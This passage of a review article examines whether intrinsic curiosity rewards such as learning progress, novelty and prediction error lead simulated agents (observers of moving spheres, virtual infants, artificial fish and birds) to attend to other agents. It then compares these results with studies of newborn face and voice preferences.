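| Novelty | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 | 2 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 | 0 |

The researchers counted a reward as causing noise fixation if its observer's ratio of lifelike to random watching in the noisy room was more than two standard deviations below the random observer's. They counted it as causing indifference if the ratio in the mixed room was within two standard deviations of the random observer's.

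Rewarding prediction error failed because the random spheres always produced the largest errors. Rewarding disagreement failed because the three models never settled on a common forecast, although in principle models trained on the same random motion could all learn to predict its average. Rewarding novelty failed because the random spheres wandered over the widest range of positions and so kept producing unfamiliar scenes. In the noisy room, all three rewards led to worse world models than looking at random did.

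The advantage of γ-progress is clearer in direction than in size. It had the best final performance for six of the eight behaviours in the mixed room and for all eight in the noisy room. But the average ratios of 7.83 and 13.79 have standard errors of 3.57 and 5.29, which suggests that a few very large ratios account for much of the averages. The performance graphs also show only the best five of ten runs for each condition. This makes the results look more consistent than they are and leaves out how often a reward fails, which a designer who wants a robot to take an interest in people would need to know.

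The failure counts also depend on the room. *Learning in Social Environments with Curious Neural Agents* (Sano, De Freitas and colleagues, 2020), another companion paper, reports only on the mixed room, where no reward caused noise fixation for more than five behaviours. An observer with a poor curiosity reward may therefore seem interested in other agents until its surroundings become noisier.

γ-progress is still in use as a point of comparison, with less striking results. It made a weaker showing in a follow-up study with simulated infants, *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023). Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, included it among 20 intrinsic rewards that they tried in a simulated fruit fly. The reward that best matched the behaviour and brain activity of real flies was one for acquiring a varied set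 of distinguishable skills.

### How long the interest lasted

The observers with γ-progress spent much more time watching lifelike spheres than the others did. Kim and colleagues analysed 371 runs to see which features of the set-up predicted the ratio of time with a lifelike sphere in view to time with a random one. The baseline ratio, for random looking and the rule-governed version of reaching, was 0.80. γ-progress raised it by 2.24, while prediction error lowered it by 0.79, almost to zero.

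The peekaboo spheres, the only ones that responded to the observer, attracted no more attention than the reaching ones. This result therefore gives no sign that contingency in itself matters to a learner that rewards its own progress. Mimicry and the partly random version of chasing attracted more attention than either, but both involve two spheres. The world model's loss adds up the errors on all the spheres in view, so a pair may simply have offered more progress than a single sphere.

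Attention to the lifelike spheres often rose early in a run and later fell. At first the current model improves quickly while the old model changes slowly, and the difference between their errors gives a large reward. Once the current model stops improving much, the old one gradually catches up and the reward disappears. Kim and colleagues describe the observer as "losing interest" when its predictions become accurate. Because the old model takes thousands of steps to catch up, the observer should keep watching the spheres somewhat after it has stopped learning much about them.

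This loss of interest is useful if the observer's only purpose is to build a good world model, because it frees time for whatever the observer still predicts badly. It is less desirable in a machine meant to stay interested in people. A household robot with this reward would probably study a new visitor closely and pay less and less attention to the family it lived with. There is far more to learn about people than about a sphere with a fixed program, but a robot with a limited world model could stop improving, and so lose interest, long before it understood anyone well.

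The observer's interest might last longer if the agents around it were also learning. Kim and colleagues propose an experiment in which every agent is curious. Each would change as the others adapted to it, so there might always be something new to learn. This could fail if the agents changed faster than the observer could learn, because their behavior would then look like noise. If interest has to continue after learning progress stops, the designer needs another reward, and a social drive is the obvious candidate.

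### A separate predictor for each agent

The observer's world model is divided into several networks, each of which predicts a single sphere or a group of spheres that affect one another. A chaser and the sphere it pursues share a network, for example, because each one's movement depends on the other's. Kim and colleagues first tried a single network for all the spheres but abandoned it because it didn't work. In a later comparison, they trained both designs on the same recorded scenes, so that differences in where an observer looked could not affect the result. The divided model made much smaller errors. They left peekaboo out of this comparison because a recording cannot respond to the observer.

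Kim and colleagues suggest that the divided model does better because it ignores coincidences. If one sphere happens to turn left whenever a sphere in another quarter stops, a single network may learn a connection that does not exist. Separate networks cannot make this mistake, because none receives information about movements outside its own group.

The researchers compare this design to theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do by working out what they believe, want and intend. Theory of mind also involves a separate account of each individual, because a person's beliefs explain that person's actions and not a neighbour's. The researchers suggest that it may serve partly to separate the causes of different people's behaviour when an observer can see only part of what is going on. They call the connection "at best partial". The networks predict positions, and nothing in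 their design or training requires them to represent a goal or a belief. The periodic sphere also has its own network, so the networks are divided by independent cause, whether or not that cause resembles a mind.

The division affected how well the observer predicted the spheres but had no detectable effect on which ones it watched. In the analysis of 371 runs, attention depended strongly on the choice of reward but not on the design of the world model. For a designer, making a machine interested in other agents may therefore be a separate problem from giving it a suitable way to represent them.

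The researchers also told the observer which spheres belonged together. A child at a playground has to work out unaided that two running children are playing the same game while a third is on her own. Kim and colleagues leave learning the groups from observation to future work.

### Comparisons with human attention

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study with twelve adults to see whether people's attention follows a similar pattern. The participants wore eye trackers and watched small, identical, ball-shaped robots on a mat. Some stayed still, and others moved in a repeating pattern, at random or in a lifelike way. The adults soon concentrated on the lifelike robots and divided their attention among the four kinds in roughly the same way as the γ-progress observer.

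The researchers say that the pilot is too small to show which model fits people best. It also cannot show where the adults' preference came from, or whether an inborn bias is necessary. After decades with other people, an adult would probably recognise a chase between two balls at once, whether this ability began as general curiosity or as an inborn bias.

A second analysis used the simulated observers as a stand-in for children who develop differently. The researchers trained two statistical models to predict whether the accuracy of an observer's final predictions would be high, medium or low. One model used the observer's attention up to a given time, measured as the shares of time it had spent watching the lifelike and the random spheres. The other used the accuracy of its predictions up to the same time. The attention model predicted final accuracy better for most of training, and the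 accuracy model did better only towards the end.

This happened because the observers differed mainly in their curiosity rewards. An observer's early attention was a clue to which reward it had, and the reward largely determined how much it would learn. Kim and colleagues hope that a similar measure, such as where a baby looks, could one day help doctors recognise autism earlier. In *Towards Modeling the Developmental Variability of Human Attention*, they call the analysis "just a toy model", and nobody knows whether children differ in anything like the way that observers rewarded for γ-progress differ from those rewarded for prediction error. But the analysis shows how a small difference in early attention could grow into a large difference in social knowledge, even between observers with the same ability to learn.

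### Whether an animacy detector is necessary

Sano and colleagues conclude that their results suggest attention to lifelike movement could come from a general drive to learn, rather than from a built-in brain module for detecting living things, which is a standard view in psychology. This supports the first hypothesis about people, that general curiosity is enough. The evidence is better than that from the play-mat experiment because this learner had other things to watch, including some that were traps.

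But the lifeless spheres were either very easy or impossible to predict, and only the lifelike ones lay in between. No quarter of the room contained something complicated, learnable and lifeless, such as a ball rolling through a maze of ramps or an elaborate machine. An observer that preferred moderately predictable movement would have behaved the same way. The experiment shows that γ-progress can find learnable movement among distractions, but the observer watched lifelike agents because the researchers had given them most of the learnable movement.

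The observer also had a much easier task than an infant. A program gave it the exact positions of the objects and of any spheres in view, so it never had to pick out a moving figure from a camera image. It had no body and no way to point or exchange meaningful glances. The spheres followed scripts, and almost everything that determined their next move was visible, unlike the beliefs and wishes behind people's actions.

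### Faces and hands in a sitcom

An earlier experiment used images of real people, though they were actors. In *Deep Curiosity Loops in Social Environments*, Barkan and Gordon (2018) trained a curious learner on ten seasons of the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. They kept 7,855 shots in which the camera hardly moved, a total of 203,780 frames at five frames per second. The reward was prediction error, the same kind of reward that led the observer in the room to watch random spheres.

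The learner used a simple network to predict the next frame from the current one. A second network estimated, for every point in a single frame, how much prediction error the learner would accumulate by looking there. Treating every point as a possible place to look allowed the learner to train on a recording it could not influence.

The first network learned hardly anything. It ended up predicting that the next frame would be the same as the current one, so its error at any point equaled the amount of change there. In a sitcom, most of the change comes from people. Barkan and Gordon checked about 100,000 pairs of successive frames in which a standard program had found a face, and in all but three pairs the picture changed more inside the face region than outside it.

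The second network therefore learned to give high values to faces and hands, although nobody had labelled either. Barkan and Gordon tested these values as a face detector, treating the standard program's results as correct. The detector scored 0.877 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At its best setting, it found 86 per cent of the faces the standard program had marked and wrongly marked 18 per cent of the rest. Some of these errors were probably hands, which the network could not distinguish from faces.

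The second network worked from single frames, so it could not detect movement directly. It had learned the appearance of things that usually move. This is an attentional bias towards faces, like the one in the second hypothesis about people, except that the learner acquired it from experience.

Prediction error led one learner to watch random spheres and the other to watch people because their surroundings were different. A sitcom takes place mostly indoors, among furniture that stays still, and the actors supply nearly all the movement. Rain on a window or a flickering television would probably have competed with them for the learner's attention. Barkan and Gordon propose training the learner on other material, such as National Geographic films, to see what it would pick out. They also cite research showing that faces are very common in what infants see during their first year, and that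 hands become more common in the second. If caregivers arrange an infant's surroundings so that people fill most of its view, even a crude form of curiosity might be enough to get the infant looking at them.

The sitcom learner would also stay interested in faces, because its error in predicting what the actors would do never fell. The γ-progress observer, by contrast, turned away from the lifelike spheres once it could predict them.

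## Simulated infants and fish raised among other agents

The observer in the room of spheres could only turn its head, and the sitcom learner could not even do that. Neither had to act to make another agent do something interesting. Three of the researchers who worked on the observer later joined Chris Doyle and others on *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, which gave a virtual infant arms and an adult caregiver. They tested whether an infant with no reward except curiosity would learn to get the adult to play, and which kind of curiosity would help most.

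### A caregiver that waits for a signal

The infant shared a closed room with the caregiver, a pink ball and a green ball. It had shoulder and elbow joints, and at each step it chose one of 13 actions, such as turning, moving forward or rotating a joint. It could see 120 degrees in front of it and received the exact position and speed of anything in view. Its world model estimated where everything else was. The infant could push the balls, but only the caregiver could pick them up and throw them.

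A script controlled the caregiver. Each episode lasted 2,000 steps (200 simulated seconds) and began with the caregiver standing and watching the infant. The caregiver started a game only if the infant pointed, which meant facing something and holding an arm straight out for half a second. The game depended on what the infant pointed at.

| Infant points at | Game | What the caregiver does |
|---|---|---|
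| The caregiver | Hide and seek | Moves to a spot behind the infant, waits until the infant looks at it, then moves to another spot behind the infant |
| The pink ball | Roll | Fetches the ball, waits until the infant looks, rolls the ball to the infant, then fetches it again |
| The green ball | Chase | Keeps fetching the ball and throwing it so that it bounces around the room |

If the infant never pointed, the caregiver watched it for the whole episode. Whether hide and seek and the rolling game continued depended on where the infant looked, but the chasing game, once started, continued no matter where the infant looked.

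### Five kinds of curiosity

Doyle and colleagues compared five rewards: prediction error, disagreement among ten models, novelty (measured by random network distillation), and two versions of learning progress (δ-progress and γ-progress). They trained three infants with each reward for 20 million steps (10,000 episodes) and compared them with infants that acted at random. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each game began.

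| Reward | Hide and seek | Roll | Chase | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| δ-progress | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| γ-progress | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

The random infants show how often pointing happened by accident. They hardly left their starting position, but they swung their arms and often ended up holding one out towards the caregiver. Compared with acting at random, novelty and disagreement more than doubled the number of games, δ-progress made no clear difference, and γ-progress cut the number to about a third.

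An infant that starts a game may have little interest in the caregiver. The infants rewarded for prediction error mostly chose the rolling game, but they used the caregiver mainly to get a ball, and spent most of the game knocking it back and forth between their own arms. Their world models never became good at predicting this, even though they had more practice at it than the other infants' models. Doyle and colleagues count this behavior as noise fixation, although the ball obeyed the simulated laws of physics.

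The infants rewarded for novelty or disagreement divided their time among all three games. The mix stayed fairly steady under novelty, while under disagreement the favourite changed as training went on. Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise from curiosity without a social reward or a special module for dealing with people. They find the success of novelty surprising, because a novelty reward ignores how well the infant predicts anything. But every infant's policy still received the internal state of its world model as input, so the experiment doesn't show that an infant could manage without a world model. Doyle and colleagues also doubt that novelty alone explains the behaviour of human infants, who pay extra attention to objects that violate their expectations.

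### Why learning progress did badly

In the room of spheres, γ-progress did best, well ahead of novelty and disagreement. With the simulated infants, this order was almost reversed. Doyle and colleagues do not explain why, and they designed none of their experiments to find out, so the possible reasons are mostly conjecture.

Unlike both rooms that Kim and colleagues built, the infant's room had no random distractor. In their rooms, observers rewarded for novelty or disagreement often watched the distractors. The nearest thing to one in the infant's room was a hard-to-predict ball, and only the infants rewarded for prediction error became stuck on it. The missing distractor may explain why novelty and disagreement did so well. Adding a third ball that moved at random would test this. But the missing distractor wouldn't explain why infants rewarded for γ-progress started fewer games than infants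 that weren't learning to seek any reward.

A better explanation for that may be that the infant had to find a gesture and hold it to trigger the caregiver's behaviour. The spheres moved whether or not anyone had watched them before, so the observer only had to turn round to find something to learn. A learner rewarded for progress gets no reward until its predictions start to improve, and the infant could improve its predictions of its own arms straight away. Learners rewarded for novelty or disagreement get a reward for an unfamiliar scene before they have made any progress on it. If γ-progress infants settled into movements they were getting better at predicting, they would have pointed by accident less often than infants that flailed at random. This fits the figures, but Doyle and colleagues did not test it.

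The reward settings may also have mattered. γ-progress had kept the observer interested only if it compared the current world model with a sufficiently old one. The observer updated its world model every 40 steps, but the infant updated its own only between episodes of 2,000 steps, so the same γ would cover a different stretch of experience. Some evidence suggests that the choice of older model matters here, because the two progress rewards differ only in this choice, and δ-progress infants started three times as many games as γ-progress infants.

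Finally, the studies measured different behaviors. The observer earned credit for watching, while an infant that watched the caregiver closely but never pointed would score zero in the table.

The number of games alone can understate how much an infant learned, as the results for δ-progress show. Doyle and colleagues tested each infant's world model by having it predict ten steps ahead in experience that other infants had collected. Infants rewarded for novelty or disagreement predicted better than those that acted at random or pursued prediction error or γ-progress. Infants rewarded for δ-progress also predicted well, although they approached the caregiver about as often as infants that acted at random. They had played less than half as often as the novelty infants and seen a narrower range of situations, but they may have spent their time on more useful experiences.

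### A less responsive caregiver

The second experiment varied how often the caregiver responded to pointing. A random draw at the start of each episode determined whether it would respond at all. Doyle and colleagues trained separate infants with response rates of 1, 5, 20, 80, 95 and 99 per cent, for 10 million steps each. They used only the disagreement reward, which had produced both varied behaviour and good predictions in the first experiment.

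They then tested the world models on experiences from infants with responsive caregivers (95 or 99 per cent) and unresponsive ones (1 or 5 per cent), and measured the errors separately for the infant's own body, each ball and the caregiver. Responsive caregivers made the outside world harder to predict, because balls flew about and the caregiver kept moving. With an unresponsive caregiver, the infant's own body was harder to predict, apparently because the infant had little going on around it and explored its own arms instead.

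Infants with more responsive caregivers became much better at predicting the balls and the caregiver in lively scenes, and only slightly worse at predicting them in quiet ones. In predicting their own bodies, the gains and losses roughly balanced. The pattern was the same early and late in training. Doyle and colleagues suggest that an attentive caregiver turns an infant's small actions into large events, which give a curious learner something to learn.

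The experiment can't separate the effect of responsiveness from that of activity, because an unresponsive caregiver stood still for the whole episode. A caregiver that played the same games at times of its own choosing might have taught the infant just as much about flying balls. Testing this would require replaying one infant's games to another, at times unrelated to what the second infant did. Researchers have varied responsiveness this way with real babies and adults, for whom responsiveness may matter in itself.

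### Groups of curious learners

The virtual caregiver never learned, but Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University raised groups of curious learners together, as Kim and colleagues had proposed, so that each agent's companions were changing too. In the first study, *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) raised ten simulated birds in a bare white room. Each bird saw through a camera, whereas the simulated infant had received exact positions. Its reward was prediction error, calculated with the 2017 filter that ignores changes unrelated to the agent's own actions, minus a small penalty for moving.

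After a million steps of training, the researchers stopped all learning and measured the average distance from each bird to its nearest neighbour. They divided this by the distance expected if the birds were scattered at random, so 1 means no grouping and smaller values mean closer groups. The birds scored 0.22. In a fenced field with grass and a view of trees and mountains, birds raised together scored 0.40, while birds raised alone scored 1.19 and largely ignored one another.

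The laboratory then turned to fish, because researchers can control everything a young fish sees. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) built virtual copies of tanks from published experiments on zebrafish, raised artificial fish in them and gave both kinds the same tests. In the first experiment, 20 artificial fish grew up together over two million steps. The researchers saved the fish's networks at 20 points and compared them with 20 days of data on real fish. The match between training time and days is arbitrary, so the comparison can show the order and direction of changes but not their speed.

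McGraw and colleagues tried four rewards. Two were versions of prediction error, one was novelty, and the fourth was larger when the fish's network represented two successive views more differently. All four are higher for unpredictable or unfamiliar things, and none measures learning progress.

With every reward, the fish swam closer together as training went on, as real zebrafish do when they grow. To measure the strength of the attraction, the researchers borrowed a rule from the study of real fish. If a fish has N₁ companions on one side and N₂ on the other, the probability that it turns towards the first side is

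P = p · N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p) · ½,

where p is the share of the time that the fish is responding to the others. During that time it turns towards a companion picked at random, and otherwise it is equally likely to turn either way. With p = 0.54, for example, a fish with two companions on its left and one on its right turns left 59 per cent of the time.

In real zebrafish, p rises from 0.01 at six days to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. The artificial fish reached at least the adult value with all four rewards, although the researchers had not fitted them to data from real fish. Their behaviour differed from that of real fish in two ways. When all the companions were on one side, the real fish were as likely to turn towards one fish as towards three, as the rule predicts, but the artificial fish were more likely to turn towards three. The artificial fish also followed one another in line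 more than they swam side by side, probably because they had a single camera at the front, whereas real fish have an eye on each side.

The choice of reward made a large difference to the virtual infants and a small one to the fish. This is probably because other fish were almost the only moving things in a tank with plain white walls, so any reward for seeking the unpredictable would draw a fish towards the others. A second experiment used a more realistic sea floor with drifting particles and flickering light, and the fish still formed groups with all four rewards. This is some evidence that mild distractions don't matter, though the particles may have been too faint in a 64-by-64-pixel image to distract from a brightly coloured fish.

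### Why curious fish prefer familiar company

UT Austin's *Zebrafish choose adult companions based on experience as juveniles* (2004) describes the original experiment, which used ordinary striped zebrafish and a variety that lacks stripes because of a single mutation. Fish of both kinds preferred to join the kind they had grown up with, even if they looked different themselves.

McGraw and colleagues raised four orange artificial fish in one virtual cup and four blue ones in another. They then stopped all learning and placed each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one 1,000 times. Real fish had spent about 62 per cent of their time with the familiar kind, while most of the artificial fish spent nearly all of it there. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) describes an earlier version of the experiment and gives more detail on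 individual differences. The artificial fish spent an average of 85.9 per cent of their time with the familiar shoal, but five of the eight spent over 90 per cent and the other three only 55 to 63 per cent. All eight had the same learning algorithm and the same kind of upbringing, and differed only in their random starting connections and in what happened to them in the cup.

The orange fish approached orange shoals out of a habit it acquired in training, even though a blue shoal should be more interesting to a fish that has seen orange fish all its life. During training, its companions were the least predictable things in its cup, so the reward shaped its policy to favour movements that kept orange shapes in view. The researchers then switched off both the reward and the learning. The policy still responded to orange as it had before, and it had never learned any response to blue.

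The preference therefore depends on learning coming to a stop. In the artificial fish, the learning rate fell steadily to zero during training. McGraw and colleagues say that fish that kept learning would keep seeking unpredictable experiences and would probably not come to favour their own group. They justify the cut-off by pointing to sensitive periods in animals, such as the short time after hatching when a chick becomes attached to whatever it sees moving.

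Real fish seem to stay more flexible than that. According to Harvard MCB's *How Experience Shapes the Social Brain*, young zebrafish quickly adjust their social preferences to how crowded their recent groups have been, and the effect lasts long after their surroundings change. This finding is about crowding, not colour, so it doesn't contradict the pigment results, but it is hard to reconcile with a network that stops changing altogether.

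An agent may also be able to keep a stable preference without stopping all learning. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, argue that the usual curiosity rewards, including γ-progress, run out as a behaviour is repeated, so no behaviour lasts. They instead gave a simulated zebrafish a frozen copy of a world model it had learned in an earlier environment. The fish keeps learning, and its reward depends on how much its current model disagrees with the frozen one, compared with how much it has disagreed recently. Because the frozen model doesn't change, the disagreement doesn't fade. In the test, the fish could not move forward however hard it swam. Real zebrafish in this situation switch between struggling and giving up, and of the rewards tested, only the new one reliably reproduced that pattern. The simulated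 fish was alone, so it is unknown whether such a reward would sustain an interest in companions.

### What the fish needed in order to group

When McGraw and colleagues raised fish alone in the colour experiment, the fish showed little or no preference for either shoal. Fish whose curiosity reward was a thousandth of its normal strength generally showed none either. The researchers conclude that social preferences need both experience of companions and a strong drive to seek information, and that evolution would not have had to build in anything specifically social.

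Neither test fully supports this. The fish raised alone met others only after their learning had stopped, so they had no chance to find the others interesting. If they had still been learning, other fish would have been the newest and least predictable things they had seen. The test with weak curiosity shows that a fish with almost no reward learns almost nothing, whatever the reward is for. The simulated birds also failed to group when their curiosity was weak, but they were penalized for moving, so they may have learned that the penalty outweighed the reward.

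McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that curiosity is sufficient for this behaviour, and that other kinds of learning might produce it too. They suggest that their fish were more sociable than real ones because real fish also have to eat and keep warm, while the artificial fish only had to satisfy their curiosity.

Real fish may also have some built-in help. Neuroscience News' *Oxytocin in a Developing Fish Brain Determines Later Social Behavior* reports that zebrafish whose brains lacked the hormone oxytocin during their first two weeks were worse at interacting socially later in life. Many biologists associate oxytocin with social bonds, so this could be a sign of a social drive. But the same research found that oxytocin-producing cells are critical for the development of cells that produce dopamine, which is involved in many kinds of reward. The lack of oxytocin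 might therefore have damaged a general drive, either as well as a social one or instead of it.

### Keeping company and learning about others

The fish studies give no direct evidence that fish learn about their companions, though a fish that stays close to others has plenty of opportunity to do so. McGraw and colleagues measured where the fish swam and which way they turned, but did not report whether a fish could predict a companion's next move. Doyle and colleagues did check what the infants' world models could predict about the caregiver.

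The researchers showed each fish's network 600 still pictures of every arrangement of companions and recorded which way it would turn. The networks turned towards other fish. Appearance alone was enough, as it was for the sitcom learner, which suggests that the fish needed very little knowledge. A fish with such a policy can stay with its group for life without being able to predict what the others will do next.

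The birds provide stronger evidence that an agent can seek out a companion without understanding it. In a final experiment, Lee and colleagues raised each bird alone with a single object that moved about at random. After learning had stopped, the bird preferred this object to others that differed from it in shape or colour. The researchers compare this to imprinting, a chick's early attachment. But the bird could learn almost nothing about the object's behaviour except its position and the fact that it moved in bursts of ten steps. The bird's interest began as noise fixation and became an attachment when its learning was stopped.

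Groups can also form for reasons unrelated to curiosity. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) gave simulated agents a drive for empowerment, meaning influence over what they will later observe. Both a flock and a pair of agents joined by a tendon developed characteristic ways of organising themselves. Someone who saw only a group's movements could not easily tell which drive produced them.

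A sharper test needs something that moves exactly like a companion but never responds. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) simulated such a test, which psychologists had devised for people. Two agents move around a circle, and each senses only whether it has met something. It can meet the other agent, which also feels the contact; the other agent's "shadow", which copies that agent's movements at a fixed distance but transmits no contact to it; or an object that never moves. People who take this test spend most of their time with each other.

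The simulated agents' curiosity reward depended on their confidence p in their own forecasts. A correct forecast earned 1 − p and a wrong one earned pⁿ, so the largest rewards came from being wrong when almost certain. Early in training the agents briefly preferred each other strongly, but by the end they had no overall preference. Fernando and colleagues explain that a forecaster of limited ability always predicts some things badly, so the agents could find surprises without a partner, for instance by leaving the stationary object and coming back to it. When the researchers replaced curiosity with rewards for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing and being influenced, most of the agents' contacts came to be with each other. The agents could earn none of these rewards from the stationary object and only a little from the shadow.

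This result counts against the idea that any form of curiosity will lead a learner to other agents, but it is weaker evidence about learning progress, which Fernando and colleagues did not test. They rewarded surprise whether or not the forecasts were improving. The agents in the circle also had an alternative to each other's company, unlike the fish in their bare white tank.

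## Human infants: an interest present at birth or learned?

The simulated infants, birds and fish had to learn any preference they showed for company. Human babies may be born with one. Psychologists can test a baby within minutes of birth, before it has had time to get better at predicting anyone, so learning progress could hardly explain a preference for people at that age. It is much harder to show that the baby's preference is for people.

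### Faces in the first hour

In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (1975), Goren, Sarty and Wu moved head-shaped patterns in front of 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies, who had not yet seen a real face, turned their eyes and heads more to follow a drawn face than to follow two scrambled versions of it or a blank outline. Most psychologists ignored the result for years, partly because one-month-olds in other experiments showed no preference for faces. Theories of gradual learning could not explain why babies would prefer faces at birth, lose that preference and then regain it.

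Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, describe a repeat with 24 newborns, on average 37 minutes old. The experimenter saw only the blank backs of the patterns, so she could not favour one. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21. Adding features therefore increased how far their eyes followed a pattern more than arranging those features as a face did.

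| Average age | Babies | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 minutes | 24 | Following a moving pattern | Followed the face furthest |
| 5 weeks | 14 | Looking at still patterns | No preference |
| 10 weeks | 15 | Looking at still patterns | Looked longest at the face |
| 19 weeks | 15 | Looking at still patterns | 12 of the 15 looked least at the face |

Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues, in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, found that babies' tendency to follow faces further than other patterns faded during the second month, just as the preference in looking was about to appear. This counts against the change of task as an explanation for the gap at five weeks, because if following were simply a more sensitive measure than looking, two-month-olds should still follow faces further. Morton and Johnson concluded that babies have two separate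 mechanisms. The first, which they called Conspec, contains some information about the structure of a face and turns the newborn towards anything that fits. The second, Conlern, learns what people look like, at first from what Conspec turns the baby towards, and does not influence where babies look until they are about two months old.

This closely matches the second hypothesis about people, in which a bias supplies the experience and general learning builds on it. But Morton and Johnson add that by "preference" they mean only how a baby's eyes and head move, not a motivated interest. A newborn may therefore follow a face further than a scrambled face without being interested in it.

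Other researchers have found a similar dip. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reviews studies with still pictures and finds that most report no preference for faces between one and three months, but a consistent preference from about three and a half months. Very young babies are often sleepy or fussy, which could hide a preference they still have. The 19-week-olds may have shown little interest in the drawn face because they had already learned all they could from it, but nobody tested that explanation.

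### Faces or top-heavy patterns

Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, argue that newborns may respond to the arrangement of two eyes above one mouth rather than to the face itself. Newborns look longer at geometric patterns with more elements in the upper half than at the same patterns upside down. They also prefer patterns with more elements where the outline is wider. When researchers showed newborns a real face and a scrambled one with more features near the top, they preferred the scrambled one. A robot has shown a similar preference, although its program contained no template of a face, only a rule favouring patterns that matched well between the views from its two eyes.

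Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, tested a case where the two explanations predict different results. If babies like any top-heavy pattern, white squares on a dark head should attract them as much as dark squares on a white one. If they are looking for faces, only dark squares should attract them, because daylight from above leaves the eyes and mouth in shadow. Babies between half a day and a week old looked longer at the upright arrangement when the squares were dark, but had no reliable preference when the squares were white. Adding a small dark square inside each white one, like a pupil, restored the preference. The 12 babies who saw this version turned to the upright pattern 17.3 times on average and to the inverted one 12.1 times.

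Simion and Di Giorgio reply that the failure to find a preference with white squares proves little, because reversing the contrast may make any pattern harder for a newborn to pick out from its background. They also point out that newborns do not prefer human faces to monkey faces when researchers match the pictures for contrast and fineness of detail, which would be odd if newborns had a detector for people. By three months, babies prefer a real face even to a top-heavy scrambled one, so experience has made their preference more specific, whatever it was at first.

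Who is right may not matter much for explaining how an interest in people starts. Farroni and colleagues observe that an attention bias is good enough if it reliably turns babies towards faces in their normal surroundings, without too many false alarms. Few other top-heavy objects around a newborn are as large, close and mobile as a parent's face, so a crude bias would give the baby plenty of experience of people, as the still furniture in the sitcom did for a learner with no bias.

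Newborns' preference for faces was small in one study. In *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026) showed 130 newborns, 33 hours old on average, a silent 70-second video. One side of the screen showed a woman's moving, smiling face, and the other showed a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that knock into one another. The babies spent 55 per cent of their looking time on the face, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations. The effect came mostly from the girls, who spent 59 per cent of their looking time on the face, compared with 51 per cent for the boys.

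The cradle is a lifeless object whose behaviour an observer could learn, a comparison missing from the room of moving spheres. Khan and colleagues matched it to the face for size and roughly for speed, but its motion is repetitive, and they accept that some babies may have got used to it sooner. Both a bias towards faces and a preference for whatever still offers something to learn would favour the woman in this video.

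### Learning before the test

Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026), in *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?*, showed white newborns in France, two to five days old, pairs of faces, one adult and one newborn. The 21 babies who saw white faces strongly preferred the adult (by 0.95 standard deviations). The 22 who saw Chinese faces had no preference, and neither did the 23 who saw white faces upside down. A general face template, a liking for top-heavy patterns or an attraction to eyes should have produced a preference for Chinese adults too. Damon and colleagues conclude that the babies preferred the kind of face they had become familiar with. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a few days of experience are enough to shape what a baby looks at.

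*The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (Reynolds and Roth, 2018) reviews another example of fast learning. Newborns preferred their mother's face to a stranger's only if they had also heard her voice since birth. They knew her voice from the womb, and it apparently helped them learn her face.

Researchers have also tested babies before birth, when they have not yet seen a face. According to the International Congress of Infant Studies' *At First Sight*, a team led by Vincent Reid reported in 2017 that fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy turned their heads more towards three dots of light in a face-like arrangement than towards the same dots inverted. Hedrih (2025), in *Fetuses show preference for face-like patterns*, describes later experiments in which fetuses also moved the lenses of their eyes towards the face-like arrangement. However, *Fetal Origin of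 Sensorimotor Behavior* suggests that fetuses may know the layout of a face from feeling their own eyes and mouth, and may then recognise it by sight.

Chicks give cleaner evidence, because an experimenter can control everything they see. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) showed the same pictures to 40 newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face and to 13 human newborns, and both groups preferred a face. *Face detection mechanisms* reports the same bias in tortoises with no experience of faces. The simulated birds that became attached to whatever moved in their room started with no such preference. Curiosity may be able to produce an attachment like that of real chicks without this preference, but real chicks have the preference as well.

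### Eyes and voices

*Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (2002) found that babies aged two to five days looked longer at a face looking straight at them than at one looking aside. An interest in eye contact would be more clearly social than an interest in dark patches, since it concerns what another person is attending to. But Simion and Di Giorgio warn that the pictures in such tests also differ in simple visual ways, such as how finely detailed they are. When researchers replaced the eyes in a picture of a monkey with human ones, which have a visible white, newborns did not prefer the altered picture.

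Vouloumanos, Hauser and colleagues (2010), in *The Tuning of Human Neonates' Preference for Speech*, played nonsense speech, rhesus monkey calls and synthetic sounds to 30 newborns. The newborns preferred speech to the synthetic sounds but showed no preference between speech and the monkey calls. Sixteen three-month-olds preferred speech to the monkey calls. The early bias for voices, like the one for faces, seems to be broad enough to include another primate and to narrow through a few months among people. It is less certain for voices than for faces that the bias is unlearned, because a fetus hears speech for weeks before birth.

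### Toys in boxes and shapes on a screen

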